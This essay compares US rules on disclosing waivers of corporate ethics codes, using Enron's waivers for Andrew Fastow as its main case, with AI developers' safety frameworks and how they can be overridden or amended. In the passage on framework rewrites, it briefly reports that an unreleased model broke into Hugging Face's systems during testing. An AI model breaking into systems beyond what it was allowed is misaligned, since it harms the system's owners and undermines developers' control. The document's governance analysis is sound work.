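# Disclosed Waivers of Corporate Ethics Codes as a Precedent for AI Safety Overrides

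## Codes, waivers and safety frameworks: the terms of the comparison

A corporate code of ethics is a company's written standards of conduct for its leaders and employees. A waiver is the company's permission for someone to depart from the code. Since 2003, public companies in the United States have had to disclose promptly any waiver for the chief executive or a senior financial officer. Congress ordered the rule in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in response to the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose board had set aside its conflict-of-interest rules for its finance chief, Andrew Fastow.

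Companies that develop advanced AI also write rules for themselves. Their safety frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous, and what the company must do before it builds or releases a model that has them. The company's leaders can go ahead without meeting these requirements, or rewrite the framework. AI policy has not settled whether they should have to disclose such decisions, or to whom. The rule on disclosing ethics waivers is a precedent that has been in practice for more than twenty years.

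### Codes of ethics and conflicts of interest

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets and decides what public companies must tell investors. Its rules implementing section 406 define a code by its purposes, such as deterring wrongdoing and promoting honest conduct and accurate financial reports, and leave the provisions, procedures and penalties to each company (SEC, 2003). Section 406 concerns only the standards that bind a company's top executive and senior financial officers, though these are often part of a longer document that covers all employees.

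Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must also meet the exchange's requirements. The NYSE (2003) put conflicts of interest first among the topics that a code should address, ahead of confidentiality, fair dealing and the protection of company property. It defines a conflict as a situation in which someone's private interest interferes, or even appears to interfere, with the interests of the company as a whole.

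One common source of conflict is the related-party transaction, a deal between a company and one of its insiders or someone close to an insider. The SEC's disclosure rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) as *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, covers deals above $120,000, sometimes less at small companies, in which a related person has a material interest. The SEC defines related persons broadly. The term covers directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their immediate families, including in-laws and anyone who shares the household other than a tenant or an employee.

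The typical code does not forbid these deals outright, because some of them are good for the company. A founder may own the only vacant building next to the factory, or a director's firm may make a part that nobody else sells. In *Placebo Statutes?* (2010), the securities-law scholar Donald Langevoort argued that a code has to prohibit only conflicted deals that are undisclosed or unfair to the company. On his account, most codes require the officer to report the conflict and directors with no stake in the deal to decide whether its terms are fair. State corporate law normally handles disloyalty the same way. Langevoort was disagreeing with Rodrigues and Stegemoller, who, as he read their *Placebo Ethics*, expected a sound code to ban senior executives' conflicts altogether.

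Boards also keep a more general power to make exceptions, because no drafter foresees every case and a rule strict enough to stop the bad deals will stop some harmless ones. The NYSE accepts that a waiver is sometimes warranted, but its rules allow only the board or a board committee to grant one to a director or executive officer. Some companies reserve this power in very broad terms. Under *Transparency & Authenticity*, part of the insurance broker Ryan Specialty's code, the board or its audit committee "may, in its discretion, waive any violation of this Code" by a director or executive officer. That wording seems to cover past misconduct as well as plans that need permission.

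### Approving, waiving, amending and ignoring

Suppose the finance chief of a manufacturer owns a warehouse and wants to sell it to the company for $4 million. Its code lets an officer sell property to the company only if the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) knows of the officer's interest, obtains two independent appraisals and finds the price fair.

In the simplest case, the finance chief reports her interest, two appraisers value the warehouse at about $4 million, the committee finds the price fair, and she sells the building to her employer. The committee's decision is an *approval*, a decision under a procedure in the code to permit something the code would otherwise bar. Because the company followed that procedure, the sale complies with the code.

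If another buyer is waiting and the committee lets the sale go ahead without an appraisal, it has granted a *waiver*, the company's permission for a material departure from a provision of its code. The appraisal rule stays in force for the next officer who has something to sell. The decision may still be reasonable, because the directors may know the local market well and the warehouse may be worth more than she is asking.

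The board could instead remove the appraisal requirement from the code on Monday and approve the sale on Tuesday. The sale would then comply with the code. Changing the text in this way is an *amendment*, and its effects outlast the deal because later sellers won't need an appraisal either.

Suppose a finance chief sells a warehouse through a firm in her brother's name and tells nobody. Some weeks later the chief executive recognises the address and lets the matter drop. Because the chief executive now knows about the breach, the company's inaction amounts to a waiver, even though nobody signed one. The SEC calls this an *implicit waiver*, which it defines as a failure to act within a reasonable time on a material departure from the ethics code that an executive officer knows about.

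These acts are easy to tell apart here because the invented code is so specific, but looser wording would make it harder. If the code barred conflicts of interest "without the consent of the board", the directors' consent to the sale might be a waiver of the ban or an approval that the ban itself provides for. Langevoort considers the SEC's definition ambiguous on this point. He notes that insiders at Enron used the word "waiver" for a board decision that the company's code had expressly provided for as an approval.

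The label affects when shareholders find out. Public companies use Form 8-K, the "current report," to announce major events between quarterly and annual reports, usually within four business days. Item 5.05 of the form covers amendments to and waivers of the company's code of ethics, although a company may disclose them on its website instead. In *How to Read an 8-K*, the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy says many investors treat an ethics waiver as a red flag.

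A proxy statement is a slower form of disclosure. According to the SEC's *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* (2024), a company must provide one when its management asks shareholders for authority to vote their shares, usually at a meeting. The statement also covers executive pay when directors are up for election, and companies commonly use it to report related-party transactions. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in *Prepping for Proxy Season* that most proxy statements go out in the spring.

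The $4 million warehouse sale is far above the $120,000 threshold, so it belongs in the company's annual disclosures however it was approved. If the committee waived the code, shareholders should also learn within days who received the waiver and when. If the board amended the code, they should learn about the amendment within days, but not necessarily about the officer's sale. If the committee approved the sale under the existing procedure and the company does not regard that as a waiver, Item 5.05 does not require the company to tell them anything. They could then learn of a June sale only the following spring, unless another disclosure rule requires the company to report it sooner.

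### Safety frameworks and overrides

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. The research group METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first one to September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are ability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for revising the framework.

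These documents began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The statute lets developers define their own thresholds, much as the SEC let companies decide the provisions of their ethics codes. A company may have more than one such document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe. Its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

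OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two levels of threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

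The same four acts are possible under an AI safety framework. Suppose a developer's framework says that if a model can break into well-defended networks, the company may release it only after an outside team has spent four weeks attacking its safeguards and an internal safety committee has found them adequate. The company's newest model has this capability.

If the outside team completes its four weeks and the committee is satisfied, the release is an approval. A model with a dangerous ability has gone on sale, as the warehouse did, without breaking the rule. If a competitor launches a similar model in the second week and the chief executive orders the release at once, that is an *override*, a decision by someone with authority to proceed against the framework or against the judgment of the body that applies it. If the company shortens the four weeks to one, or raises the threshold until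 the model falls below it, and then releases the model in compliance with the new version, it has amended its framework. If engineers give a few large customers access before any testing, and the head of safety sees this in a log and does nothing, the company has ignored a breach.

"Override" is a slightly broader term than "waiver". OpenAI's leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendations, so it could release a model against its experts' advice without breaching the framework. That decision would override the experts while following the framework's procedure. A company that had to report only breaches of its framework could leave such a decision out, so the ambiguity in the Enron case would arise here too.

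Approval procedures and amendments are already ordinary practice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an approval procedure at Anthropic, whose framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company's decision to proceed rests partly on how much its model adds to existing risk, the report justifying that decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the company's safety work. Anthropic also amends its framework often. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July of that year, and the company keeps a public, dated log of the changes. Some changes tighten the rules, such as the one logged on April 29, 2026, which gave the Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

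The timing of an amendment can make it harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had just concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and that another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during testing. Events like these are a good reason to revise a framework that no longer fits, but they also come when a company has most to gain from a looser one. The fact that the text is changing does not show whether the company is updating the framework or loosening it for its own benefit. In this case OpenAI also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs.

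### What the comparison can test

Making an organisation announce its exceptions may lead it to grant fewer of them, grant better ones, or only call them something else. The NYSE expected that disclosure "should inhibit casual and perhaps questionable waivers", that boards would attach proper controls to the waivers they did grant, and that shareholders could judge the board by its decisions. A less hopeful prediction follows from the warehouse example. If a company must announce a waiver within days but can wait until the spring to disclose an approval, its lawyers have a reason to prefer approvals and to draft a code that makes them easy to give. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found very few disclosed waivers. On its own, that finding fits either prediction, because companies that had stopped making exceptions would file the same number of reports as companies that had renamed them.

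The comparison is between procedures: who may make an exception, what counts as one, who hears of it and how soon. The harms are very different. If the manufacturer overpays for the warehouse, its shareholders lose money, and a court can order the finance chief to pay it back. If the AI developer releases its model too early, the victims may have no connection to the company, and no court can undo an attack on a hospital's network. The incentives also differ, because the warehouse sale sets one officer's interest against the company's, which gives the other directors a reason to examine the price closely. An early release may be in the company's commercial interest, so the directors and shareholders whom the ethics-code rule relies on to object may stand to gain from it.

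## How Enron's board waived its conflict rules for Andrew Fastow

Enron began as a pipeline and power-plant business and grew into a global trader of energy contracts. In 2001 it was the seventh-largest public company in the United States, and on December 2 of that year it filed for bankruptcy. By then its board had agreed three times to let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, run private investment funds that did business with Enron while he kept his job. The funds were called LJM, apparently after the initials of Fastow's wife and children.

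The funds offered a way to ease a problem with Enron's accounts. The trading business depended on a good credit rating, which required low debt and steady earnings, but Enron's power plants and new ventures tied up money for years before they made a return. If Enron sold these assets to an outside buyer, it could take them off its books and sometimes record a gain. Outside buyers were scarce, but under the accounting rules of the time, an entity created for the purpose could count as an outsider if an independent owner controlled it and had put up at least 3% of its assets. A fund that Fastow ran could buy assets quickly because he already knew them, or it could supply the 3% for such an entity.

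Two investigations reconstructed what the board decided. In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined the deals for Enron's board, but they could not compel testimony, and Fastow declined to answer most or all of their questions. Because Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee during the period, Powers and Troubh alone wrote the judgments on the directors. Baird and Picker (2002) reprinted their chapter on oversight in *Enron*, a set of law-school readings. The second investigation, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, had subpoena power. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), draws on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents.

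### Three requests to the board

Enron's code barred full-time officers from owning part of, or sharing in the profits of, any business that dealt with the company. It allowed an exception if the officer first disclosed the interest in writing to the chairman and chief executive, who had to determine that it did "not adversely affect the best interests of the Company." Kenneth Lay held both posts, so the decision was his, and the code did not require a board vote.

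Lay asked the board to ratify his decision anyway. The idea of asking the board may have come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of Andersen's experts on professional standards, emailed David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, that a fund managed by the finance chief was a terrible idea for the business. "Conflicts galore," Neuhausen wrote, and he asked why any sane director would agree to it. Duncan agreed, and replied that Fastow had accepted a condition that the chief executive, the general counsel and the board would have to discuss and approve the plan. Andersen was relying on the board to stop a plan that Andersen's own staff thought unwise, or at least to take responsibility for it.

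The directors first considered the plan at a special meeting by telephone on June 28, 1999, two days before the quarter ended. They had received the papers by fax three days before the meeting, and the Finance Committee, which usually examined such proposals first, had not reviewed this one. LJM1's first deal concerned Enron's shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections. Enron had paid $10 million for shares that were now worth about $300 million, and it had already counted the increase as earnings, so a fall in the price would show up as a loss. LJM1 offered to protect Enron against that fall at no cost and to pay it $50 million.

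One part of the presentation was titled "Waiver of Code of Conduct". The directors ratified the waiver and approved the deal in a one-hour call that also covered a stock split, the employee share plan, a new corporate jet, a power plant in the Middle East and a reorganisation.

LJM2, a fund that would buy many assets from Enron, received more attention. The Finance Committee approved it on October 11, 1999, in a 90-minute meeting that Winokur remembered as including "a vigorous discussion." The written request was to "ratify decision of Office of the Chairman to waive Code of Conduct" so that Fastow could run the fund as its general partner. The full board agreed on October 12. On October 13, the investment bank Merrill Lynch released the fund's offering document, which Fastow had approved before the directors voted. It named two more members of Enron's finance staff, Michael Kopper and Ben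 Glisan, as principals, but neither had a waiver. No director recalled reading the document, though Robert Belfer received a copy in the mail as a potential investor and threw it away.

In October 2000 the Finance Committee and the board approved a third fund, LJM3, and a third waiver. According to the subcommittee, they did so with even less debate than before. LJM3 was never formed.

The two investigations differ over how seriously the directors took the conflict. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found "little debate or independent inquiry", while Powers and colleagues concluded that the board had approved Fastow's role with full knowledge and discussion of the conflict. These findings can be reconciled, because the directors did discuss the conflict, especially over LJM2, but relied on what Enron's managers told them and sought no other information.

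At a Senate hearing in May 2002, Winokur and Robert Jaedicke, the former chairman of the Audit Committee, said that the board had "applied" the code, not waived it. Their view had some support, because the code itself provided for Lay's approval. But all three presentations had included a request for a waiver, and Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, wrote in a letter of October 15, 2001 (also in Baird and Picker's *Enron*, 2002) that the board had waived the code for LJM1 and again for LJM2.

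### How the controls failed

The directors accepted the conflict because they expected controls to contain it, but they adopted hardly any for LJM1. They believed they were approving a single finished deal, although the papers said LJM1 might buy other assets. Within three months, LJM1 had bought part of a Brazilian power plant. The directors' main precaution was that Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, would represent the company if the terms changed. When they did, LJM1's payment rose from $50 million to $64 million. In the chapter that Baird and Picker reprinted, the investigators found no evidence that either man had approved the changes or heard about them. Directors also cited an accounting firm's opinion that the deal was fair, but the firm delivered it in August, after the deal had closed.

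Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and its chief risk officer, Richard Buy, were to review and approve every deal between Enron and LJM2. The presentation the Senate subcommittee examined mentioned only Causey. Causey thought his job was mainly to check that the right business managers had signed, and Buy thought his was to assess Enron's risk. Neither judged whether a deal as a whole was fair to Enron. Some deals apparently never reached them, including ones in which Enron bought back assets it had sold to the funds.

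The Audit Committee was to review the past year's deals annually. In February 2000 Causey gave its members a single sheet listing eight of the ten deals, each described in ten words or fewer. A year later he gave them two pages, which left out the buybacks. Each review took 10 to 15 minutes according to the Powers investigation, or 15 to 30 according to the subcommittee. Enron's approval forms set out a deal's main terms in a few pages, but no committee member asked to see one.

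When Fastow proposed LJM3 in October 2000, he described further controls to the directors. He agreed that he still owed Enron his duties as an officer, and that the board or the chairman's office could ask him to resign from the funds at any time, though this power was useful only if the directors knew when to use it. The legal department was to keep files on every deal, but investigators could not find approval forms for some deals, and other forms lacked signatures. The forms came with the boxes already ticked. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and Enron could satisfy it by not seeking outside advice.

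Fastow also told the directors that Skilling approved every deal. Skilling later testified to Congress that nobody had required him to. An Enron lawyer, Jordan Mintz, had tried several times to get Skilling's signature and failed.

At the same meeting the Finance Committee decided to review the deals every quarter. It did so once, in February 2001. When Winokur had received no report in May, he assumed there had been no deals. In August he heard that Fastow had sold his interest in the funds, and the reviews stopped. No director asked who had bought the interest. The buyer was Kopper, who had worked for Fastow until that July.

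Another control was meant to stop Fastow's subordinates from representing Enron in talks with his own fund. In February 2001 the board's committees heard that Enron's negotiators reported to executives other than Fastow. The chapter in Baird and Picker identifies at least 13 LJM2 deals in which they reported to Fastow, directly or indirectly. Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, had complained to Skilling about this in March 2000. In his notes for the meeting, McMahon wrote of being "pressured to do a deal" that he thought was bad for shareholders. Skilling remembered only a complaint about pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron, and neither man told the board.

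Glisan, who succeeded McMahon and also reported to Fastow, designed the first of four deals known as the Raptors. These were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. LJM2 put $30 million into the entity used for each deal and received about $40 million within six months. After that, the entity had little to pay Enron with except Enron's own stock and contracts for more of it. The protection failed when the investments and the stock lost value at the same time.

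Careful enforcement of the controls might not have prevented this. Most of them were meant to get Enron a fair price, but the investigators concluded that in some of these deals it was unclear whether Enron was really buying or selling anything. Causey was also badly placed to object, because his own department had helped produce the deals. The investigators thought the board should never have approved a conflict that needed so many controls.

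### What Fastow earned

Several directors believed Fastow's pay from the funds was modest. He had told the Finance Committee in May 2000 that he spent about three hours a week on the funds. That October he said Skilling was reviewing his financial interest, and the Finance Committee asked the Compensation Committee to check his pay as well.

Neither review produced a figure. Fastow gave Skilling a handwritten document. Skilling told the Powers investigators that it showed only that Fastow had much more at stake in Enron than in LJM, but he testified to Congress that it projected returns of around $5 million over five years. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the Compensation Committee, asked Enron's senior compensation officer for the outside income of all top executives, without naming Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. She did not provide the information, and he stopped pursuing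 it after asking once more.

In October 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million from the funds. On October 23 LeMaistre and another director, John Duncan, telephoned him. LeMaistre read from a script that began by thanking Fastow for his willingness to talk. Fastow, who had invested $5 million, told them he had received $45 million, with $23 million from LJM1 and $22 million from LJM2. The directors had gone more than two years without obtaining this figure. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin, and Enron put Fastow on leave the next day.

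Working from limited records, Powers and colleagues estimated that Fastow gained at least $30 million. They also found that his family foundation had received $4.5 million in about two months on a $25,000 investment in a related partnership, Southampton Place. Two other employees had invested $5,800 each and received $1 million each. The investigators saw no evidence that anyone had cleared these investments under the code.

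### Chewco: the exception nobody requested

Kopper's interest in an earlier entity, Chewco, never went through even the limited process that Fastow's did. Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, owned an investment partnership called JEDI. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to sell its share and invest in a larger partnership. Enron needed a new partner for JEDI, or JEDI's debt would appear on Enron's balance sheet. Fastow suggested Kopper, who reported to him, and Enron helped Kopper set up Chewco as the buyer.

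The code required Lay to make the same finding that Fastow would later need. The deal depended on large loan guarantees from Enron, so it went to the board's Executive Committee, which discussed it by telephone on November 5, 1997. Fastow presented it, and Kopper was also on the call. The investigators found no sign that either man mentioned Kopper's stake, or that anyone asked Lay or the committee for the finding. Skilling said he had known Kopper was involved as a manager, but not as an investor, and believed he had told the board about that role. The investigators found no other evidence that he had.

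Kopper had invested $125,000 in Chewco, and he collected $2 million in fees over three years. In March 2001 Enron bought Chewco out on terms that Kopper had apparently negotiated with Fastow, and Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million. Chewco also lacked the required 3% of independent capital. When Enron and Andersen recognised this in 2001, Enron had to correct its accounts back to 1997.

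Minutes and presentations documented the LJM waivers, so investigators could work out who had decided what. There was no such record for Chewco because nobody had made a decision about it. A requirement to disclose waivers would therefore have applied more easily to Fastow's role in LJM than to Kopper's in Chewco. The SEC's later category of implicit waivers might have covered Kopper, since Fastow was an executive officer and knew about Kopper's stake. But Fastow would have had to report the stake, and he had good reason not to.

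### What investors and directors knew

Powers and colleagues found that Enron disclosed substantial information about the LJM funds in its quarterly and annual reports and its proxy statements. But the disclosures were hard to follow and did not reveal how much Fastow stood to gain, which the investigators attributed to a deliberate effort to avoid disclosing it. Fastow's own department had influenced the drafting. Enron also told investors that the terms of its deals with the funds were reasonable compared with those it could get from outsiders, apparently without any factual basis.

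Enron's annual reports for 1999 and 2000 each covered these deals in a note of about a page, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the 2000 note "nearly unintelligible". In November 2001, after the press had begun to report on the funds, Enron described the deals much more clearly in nine pages.

This history gives reason to doubt that promptly announcing the waiver would have stopped Fastow. While the stock was rising, analysts and investors generally ignored his two roles. They became alarmed in October 2001, when Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, both connected with LJM2. A notice that the board had waived its code might have prompted questions sooner, but it would have left out the facts investors most needed unless it also gave the terms of the deals and Fastow's share of the profits.

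The directors said they too had lacked the facts. All 13 directors the subcommittee interviewed rejected the Powers investigation's conclusion that the board had failed in its oversight. They said they had reasonably relied on Enron's managers, Andersen and Vinson & Elkins. John Duncan testified that management had not told the truth. Winokur testified that nobody could blame directors for failing to fix problems that others had concealed from them.

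Good evidence supports part of this defence. Fastow told the Finance Committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected a return of about 18% on its investments. Five months later he showed the fund's investors a much higher figure, 51% according to the Powers report and 69% according to the subcommittee's. By February 2001 two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, and apparently nobody told the directors. That month, Andersen's partners met privately to discuss their concerns about LJM. A week later two of them attended an Audit Committee meeting and, as far as the investigators could tell, raised none of these concerns.

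In the chapter that Baird and Picker reprinted, the investigators accepted that the board was not at fault for failing to act on information that others had withheld, but faulted it for examining the deals so little when it had allowed the conflict on condition that its committees would review them. The subcommittee went further, finding that the directors knew about the conflict, the many deals and the large sums involved, and should therefore have demanded more detail. I find this persuasive on Fastow's pay, because the directors knew exactly what information they were missing and had already decided to ask for it.

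### From Enron to section 406

In early 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy, Congress began work on what became the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*, the effort seemed to be losing momentum until an accounting scandal broke at the telecommunications company WorldCom in late June. President Bush signed the act on July 30.

The Senate Banking Committee explained the future section 406 in one short paragraph of *Senate Report 107-205*, on its version of the bill. The committee wrote that the problems at Enron and other companies raised concerns about the ethical standards of corporations and their senior financial managers, and that investors had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a company held its financial officers to such standards. Companies would have to disclose whether they had a code of ethics for these officers and, if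 not, why not. The committee credited the provision to Senator Jon Corzine.

Neither that paragraph nor the committee's summary of the section mentions waivers or Fastow, although the enacted section covers waivers as well as codes. The report therefore connects section 406 to Enron in general, but it does not show that the committee wrote the waiver clause with Fastow's three waivers in mind. It does show that the committee was concerned about delayed disclosure more broadly. For example, the committee noted that investors often learned of company loans to executives months later, from the annual proxy materials, and it proposed disclosure within seven days.

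Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not ban deals between a company and businesses that its senior staff own or run. The Senate investigators who had studied the waivers most closely had recommended on July 8, 2002, three weeks before the act became law, that boards prohibit such deals.

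## What section 406 and the listing rules require

In section 406, Congress told the SEC to make each public company disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if it has none, explain why. The section does not require a company to have a code. *Code of ethics for senior financial officers* (2002), the section's text in the U.S. Code, covers the principal financial officer, the comptroller or principal accounting officer, and anyone who performs similar functions.

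Congress was stricter about exceptions, requiring a company that changed or waived its code to make "immediate disclosure" on Form 8-K, over the Internet or by other electronic means. The statute defines a code by three purposes: honest conduct, full and fair disclosure in periodic reports, and compliance with government rules. It does not define a waiver, name the people who may grant one or list what the company must disclose about it. The SEC had 180 days to settle these questions and issued its final rules on January 23, 2003, three days before the deadline.

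### The SEC's choices in 2003

The SEC published the rules and its reasons for them in Release 33-8177. The part on codes became Item 406 of Regulation S-K, which lists what companies must disclose besides their financial statements. The part on amendments and waivers was added to Form 8-K as Item 10 and is now Item 5.05.

The SEC added the chief executive, whom Congress had left out. It thought it reasonable to expect a company to hold its chief executive to at least the same standards as its finance officers, and some investors confirmed that they wanted to know whether companies did. A few commenters asked the SEC to include directors, all executive officers and employees too, but it added only the chief executive. At Enron, the rule would have covered the posts that Lay, Fastow and Causey held. It probably would not have covered Kopper, a subordinate in the finance department, even if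 Fastow's silence about Chewco had amounted to an implicit waiver.

The SEC had proposed six elements for a code and adopted five. A code must consist of written standards reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote:

- honest and ethical conduct, which includes dealing ethically with real or apparent conflicts between personal and professional relationships;
- full, fair, accurate, timely and understandable disclosure, both in SEC filings and in other public communications;
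- compliance with laws, rules and regulations;
- prompt internal reporting of violations to someone the code identifies;
- accountability for following the code.

The last two elements are not in the statute. The SEC also said that the person who receives reports should not be involved in the matter and should have enough authority to deal with anyone the code covers, however senior.

The SEC dropped the element on avoiding conflicts of interest, which would have had codes promote disclosing to a designated person any material transaction or relationship likely to create a conflict. The SEC reasoned that the first element already addressed this conduct. The first element does cover conflicts of interest, but a code can promote handling them ethically without telling officers to report a deal before they sign it. The remaining element on internal reporting covers violations, and by the time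 one has occurred, it may be too late to prevent the deal. The omission matters for waivers because directors cannot decide whether to waive a rule for a plan they don't know about. Companies can still include the duty, and the SEC encouraged them to write broader codes than its definition required.

The SEC also required companies with a code to give the public access to it, which the statute did not. Without the text, a reader could not tell how much a waiver had set aside. A company can file the code with its annual report, post it on its website or promise a free copy to anyone who asks. The SEC had originally proposed that every company file its code, but some commenters objected that codes were long and full of detail that would not interest investors. The SEC eased the proposal but still required public access because codes were likely to differ and some investors would want to read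 them.

Each company had to start disclosing waivers when it filed its first annual report for a fiscal year ending on or after July 15, 2003, so most companies that used the calendar year had until early 2004.

### What counts as a waiver

The SEC defined "waiver" and "implicit waiver" because several commenters asked what the terms meant. A waiver requires "approval by the registrant" (the company) and "a material departure from a provision of the code of ethics".

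Each part of this definition leaves the company some room. The SEC did not specify who must give the approval, so a chief executive's consent might count just as a board vote would. It set no threshold for "material", so the company makes the first judgment about whether a departure is large enough to report. Permission given under a procedure in the code might not count as a "departure", the ambiguity Langevoort identified.

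Without the implicit waiver category, a company could avoid disclosure by never making a decision about a breach. But the category covers only a departure from the code that "has been made known to an executive officer". It does not apply if only a junior accountant or an outside director has learned of the breach. The definition also leaves unclear whether a finance chief's own secret breach counts, though "made known" suggests that somebody else must find out.

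The SEC did not say how long the "reasonable period" for taking action is or what action would be enough. A company that reprimands the officer or reverses the deal has acted, so it seems to owe no notice under Item 5.05 even though the officer departed from the code. Shareholders therefore learn through Item 5.05 about breaches the company tolerated, but not about those it punished. The company must also disclose the date of an implicit waiver, but since there was no vote, it has to work out when the reasonable period ended.

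Item 5.05 covers only the officers named in the rule and only provisions that relate to the five elements. If a company has one code for everybody and changes a provision that affects only directors, it does not have to disclose the change under this item. The SEC limited the item this way so that companies would keep broad codes. If every exception to every provision required a filing, a company could reduce its filings by cutting provisions.

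### What the notice must contain, and when it is due

A company that grants a waiver must briefly describe its nature, name the person who received it and give the date. A company that amends its code must give the date and briefly describe the nature of the change, unless the change is technical, administrative or otherwise non-substantive. Item 5.05 does not require the company to disclose the reasons for a waiver, the value of the deal, the directors' votes or any safeguards they imposed. Enron could have met this standard in June 1999 with one sentence saying that the board had waived its conflict-of-interest rule so that Andrew Fastow could run an investment partnership that would deal with the company.

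Other rules fill part of this gap. *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules* (Posner, 2004) points out that the general ban on materially misleading omissions applies to Form 8-K. Item 1.01 of the form also requires prompt disclosure of material agreements outside the ordinary course of business. The company must give the main terms, the parties and any material relationship it or its affiliates have with them. An insider deal that is material to the company should therefore be disclosed promptly whether or not the board waived anything, but a $4 million deal at a company with billions in sales probably would not be.

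The SEC first interpreted "immediate" disclosure as disclosure within five business days. It had proposed two days, to match a wider plan for speeding up Form 8-K, but that plan was not ready, so it temporarily adopted the shorter of the form's two existing deadlines. When it completed the plan in 2004, it set a deadline of four business days for most events, starting August 23. According to Posner, commenters had worried about the short deadline and the amount of analysis the form required. The SEC then corrected Item 5.05 to give companies that posted the notice on a website the same four days.

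The four-business-day period for disclosure starts on the first business day after the event, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023), so a company that grants a waiver on a Wednesday normally has until the following Tuesday. Under SEC staff guidance (2017), a company that files its quarterly or annual report within that period can disclose the waiver there instead of in a separate filing. An investor would then have to find the waiver in a much longer document.

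A company can also disclose a waiver on its website instead of on Form 8-K, provided its latest annual report gave the address and said it would do so. Some commenters thought a website would reach too few people, but the SEC kept the option because Congress had clearly intended companies to have it. The notice must stay online for at least 12 months. After that the company can take it down, but it must keep the information for at least another five years and give it to the SEC on request. The rule gives shareholders no similar right. Form 8-K filings stay in the SEC's public database, so a researcher who searches it years later will find waivers reported on the form but miss those that companies announced only on their websites.

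Foreign companies have much longer to disclose waivers. Some commenters wanted the SEC to exempt them entirely, arguing that its rules might conflict with those of their home countries. The SEC refused because the statute applied to issuers in general, but it let foreign companies disclose the past year's amendments and waivers in their annual reports. It allowed this because, unlike domestic companies, they did not have to report specific events between annual reports. It "strongly" encouraged them to disclose sooner. Under the SEC's rule alone, a foreign company that grants a waiver in the first week of its fiscal year can wait more than a year to tell investors.

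### What the stock exchanges add

The exchanges can go further than the SEC did because they can make a code a condition of listing. But their rules cover only listed companies, which made up about 7,250 of the roughly 17,000 companies reporting to the SEC when it adopted Item 406. The rest could still go without a code if they explained why.

The current Nasdaq rule appears in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023), and the NYSE rule appears in NYSE (2016). Both rules require a public code for all directors, officers and employees, and allow only the board or one of its committees to grant waivers to directors and executive officers.

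| | SEC | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have a code? | No, but it must explain why not | Yes | Yes |
| Whose waivers must it disclose? | Chief executive and senior financial officers | Directors and executive officers | Directors and executive officers |
| Who may grant them? | Not specified | Board or board committee | Board or, since 2023, board committee |
| What must it disclose? | Nature, name and date | The waiver | The waiver and the reasons for it |
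| How soon? | Four business days | Four business days | Four business days |
| What about foreign companies? | Annual report is enough | They may follow home-country practice | Four business days since 2023 |

The NYSE rule originally required disclosure but set no deadline in days. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change as Modified by Amendment No. 1* (2009) added the four-day limit, effective January 2010, and specified that companies could use a press release, a website or Form 8-K. The exchange's commentary also covers much of what the SEC left out of its five elements. According to the NYSE, a listed company should have a policy prohibiting conflicts of interest and a way for people to report potential ones.

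The NYSE and SEC rules differ in two respects. The NYSE requires disclosure of "any waiver" for a director or executive officer, not only material departures from the code. But it requires disclosure only when the board or a committee "determines to grant" the waiver, which seems to leave out implicit waivers. A listed company that has discovered a breach by its finance chief and done nothing may therefore have to disclose the waiver under the SEC's rules but not under the NYSE's.

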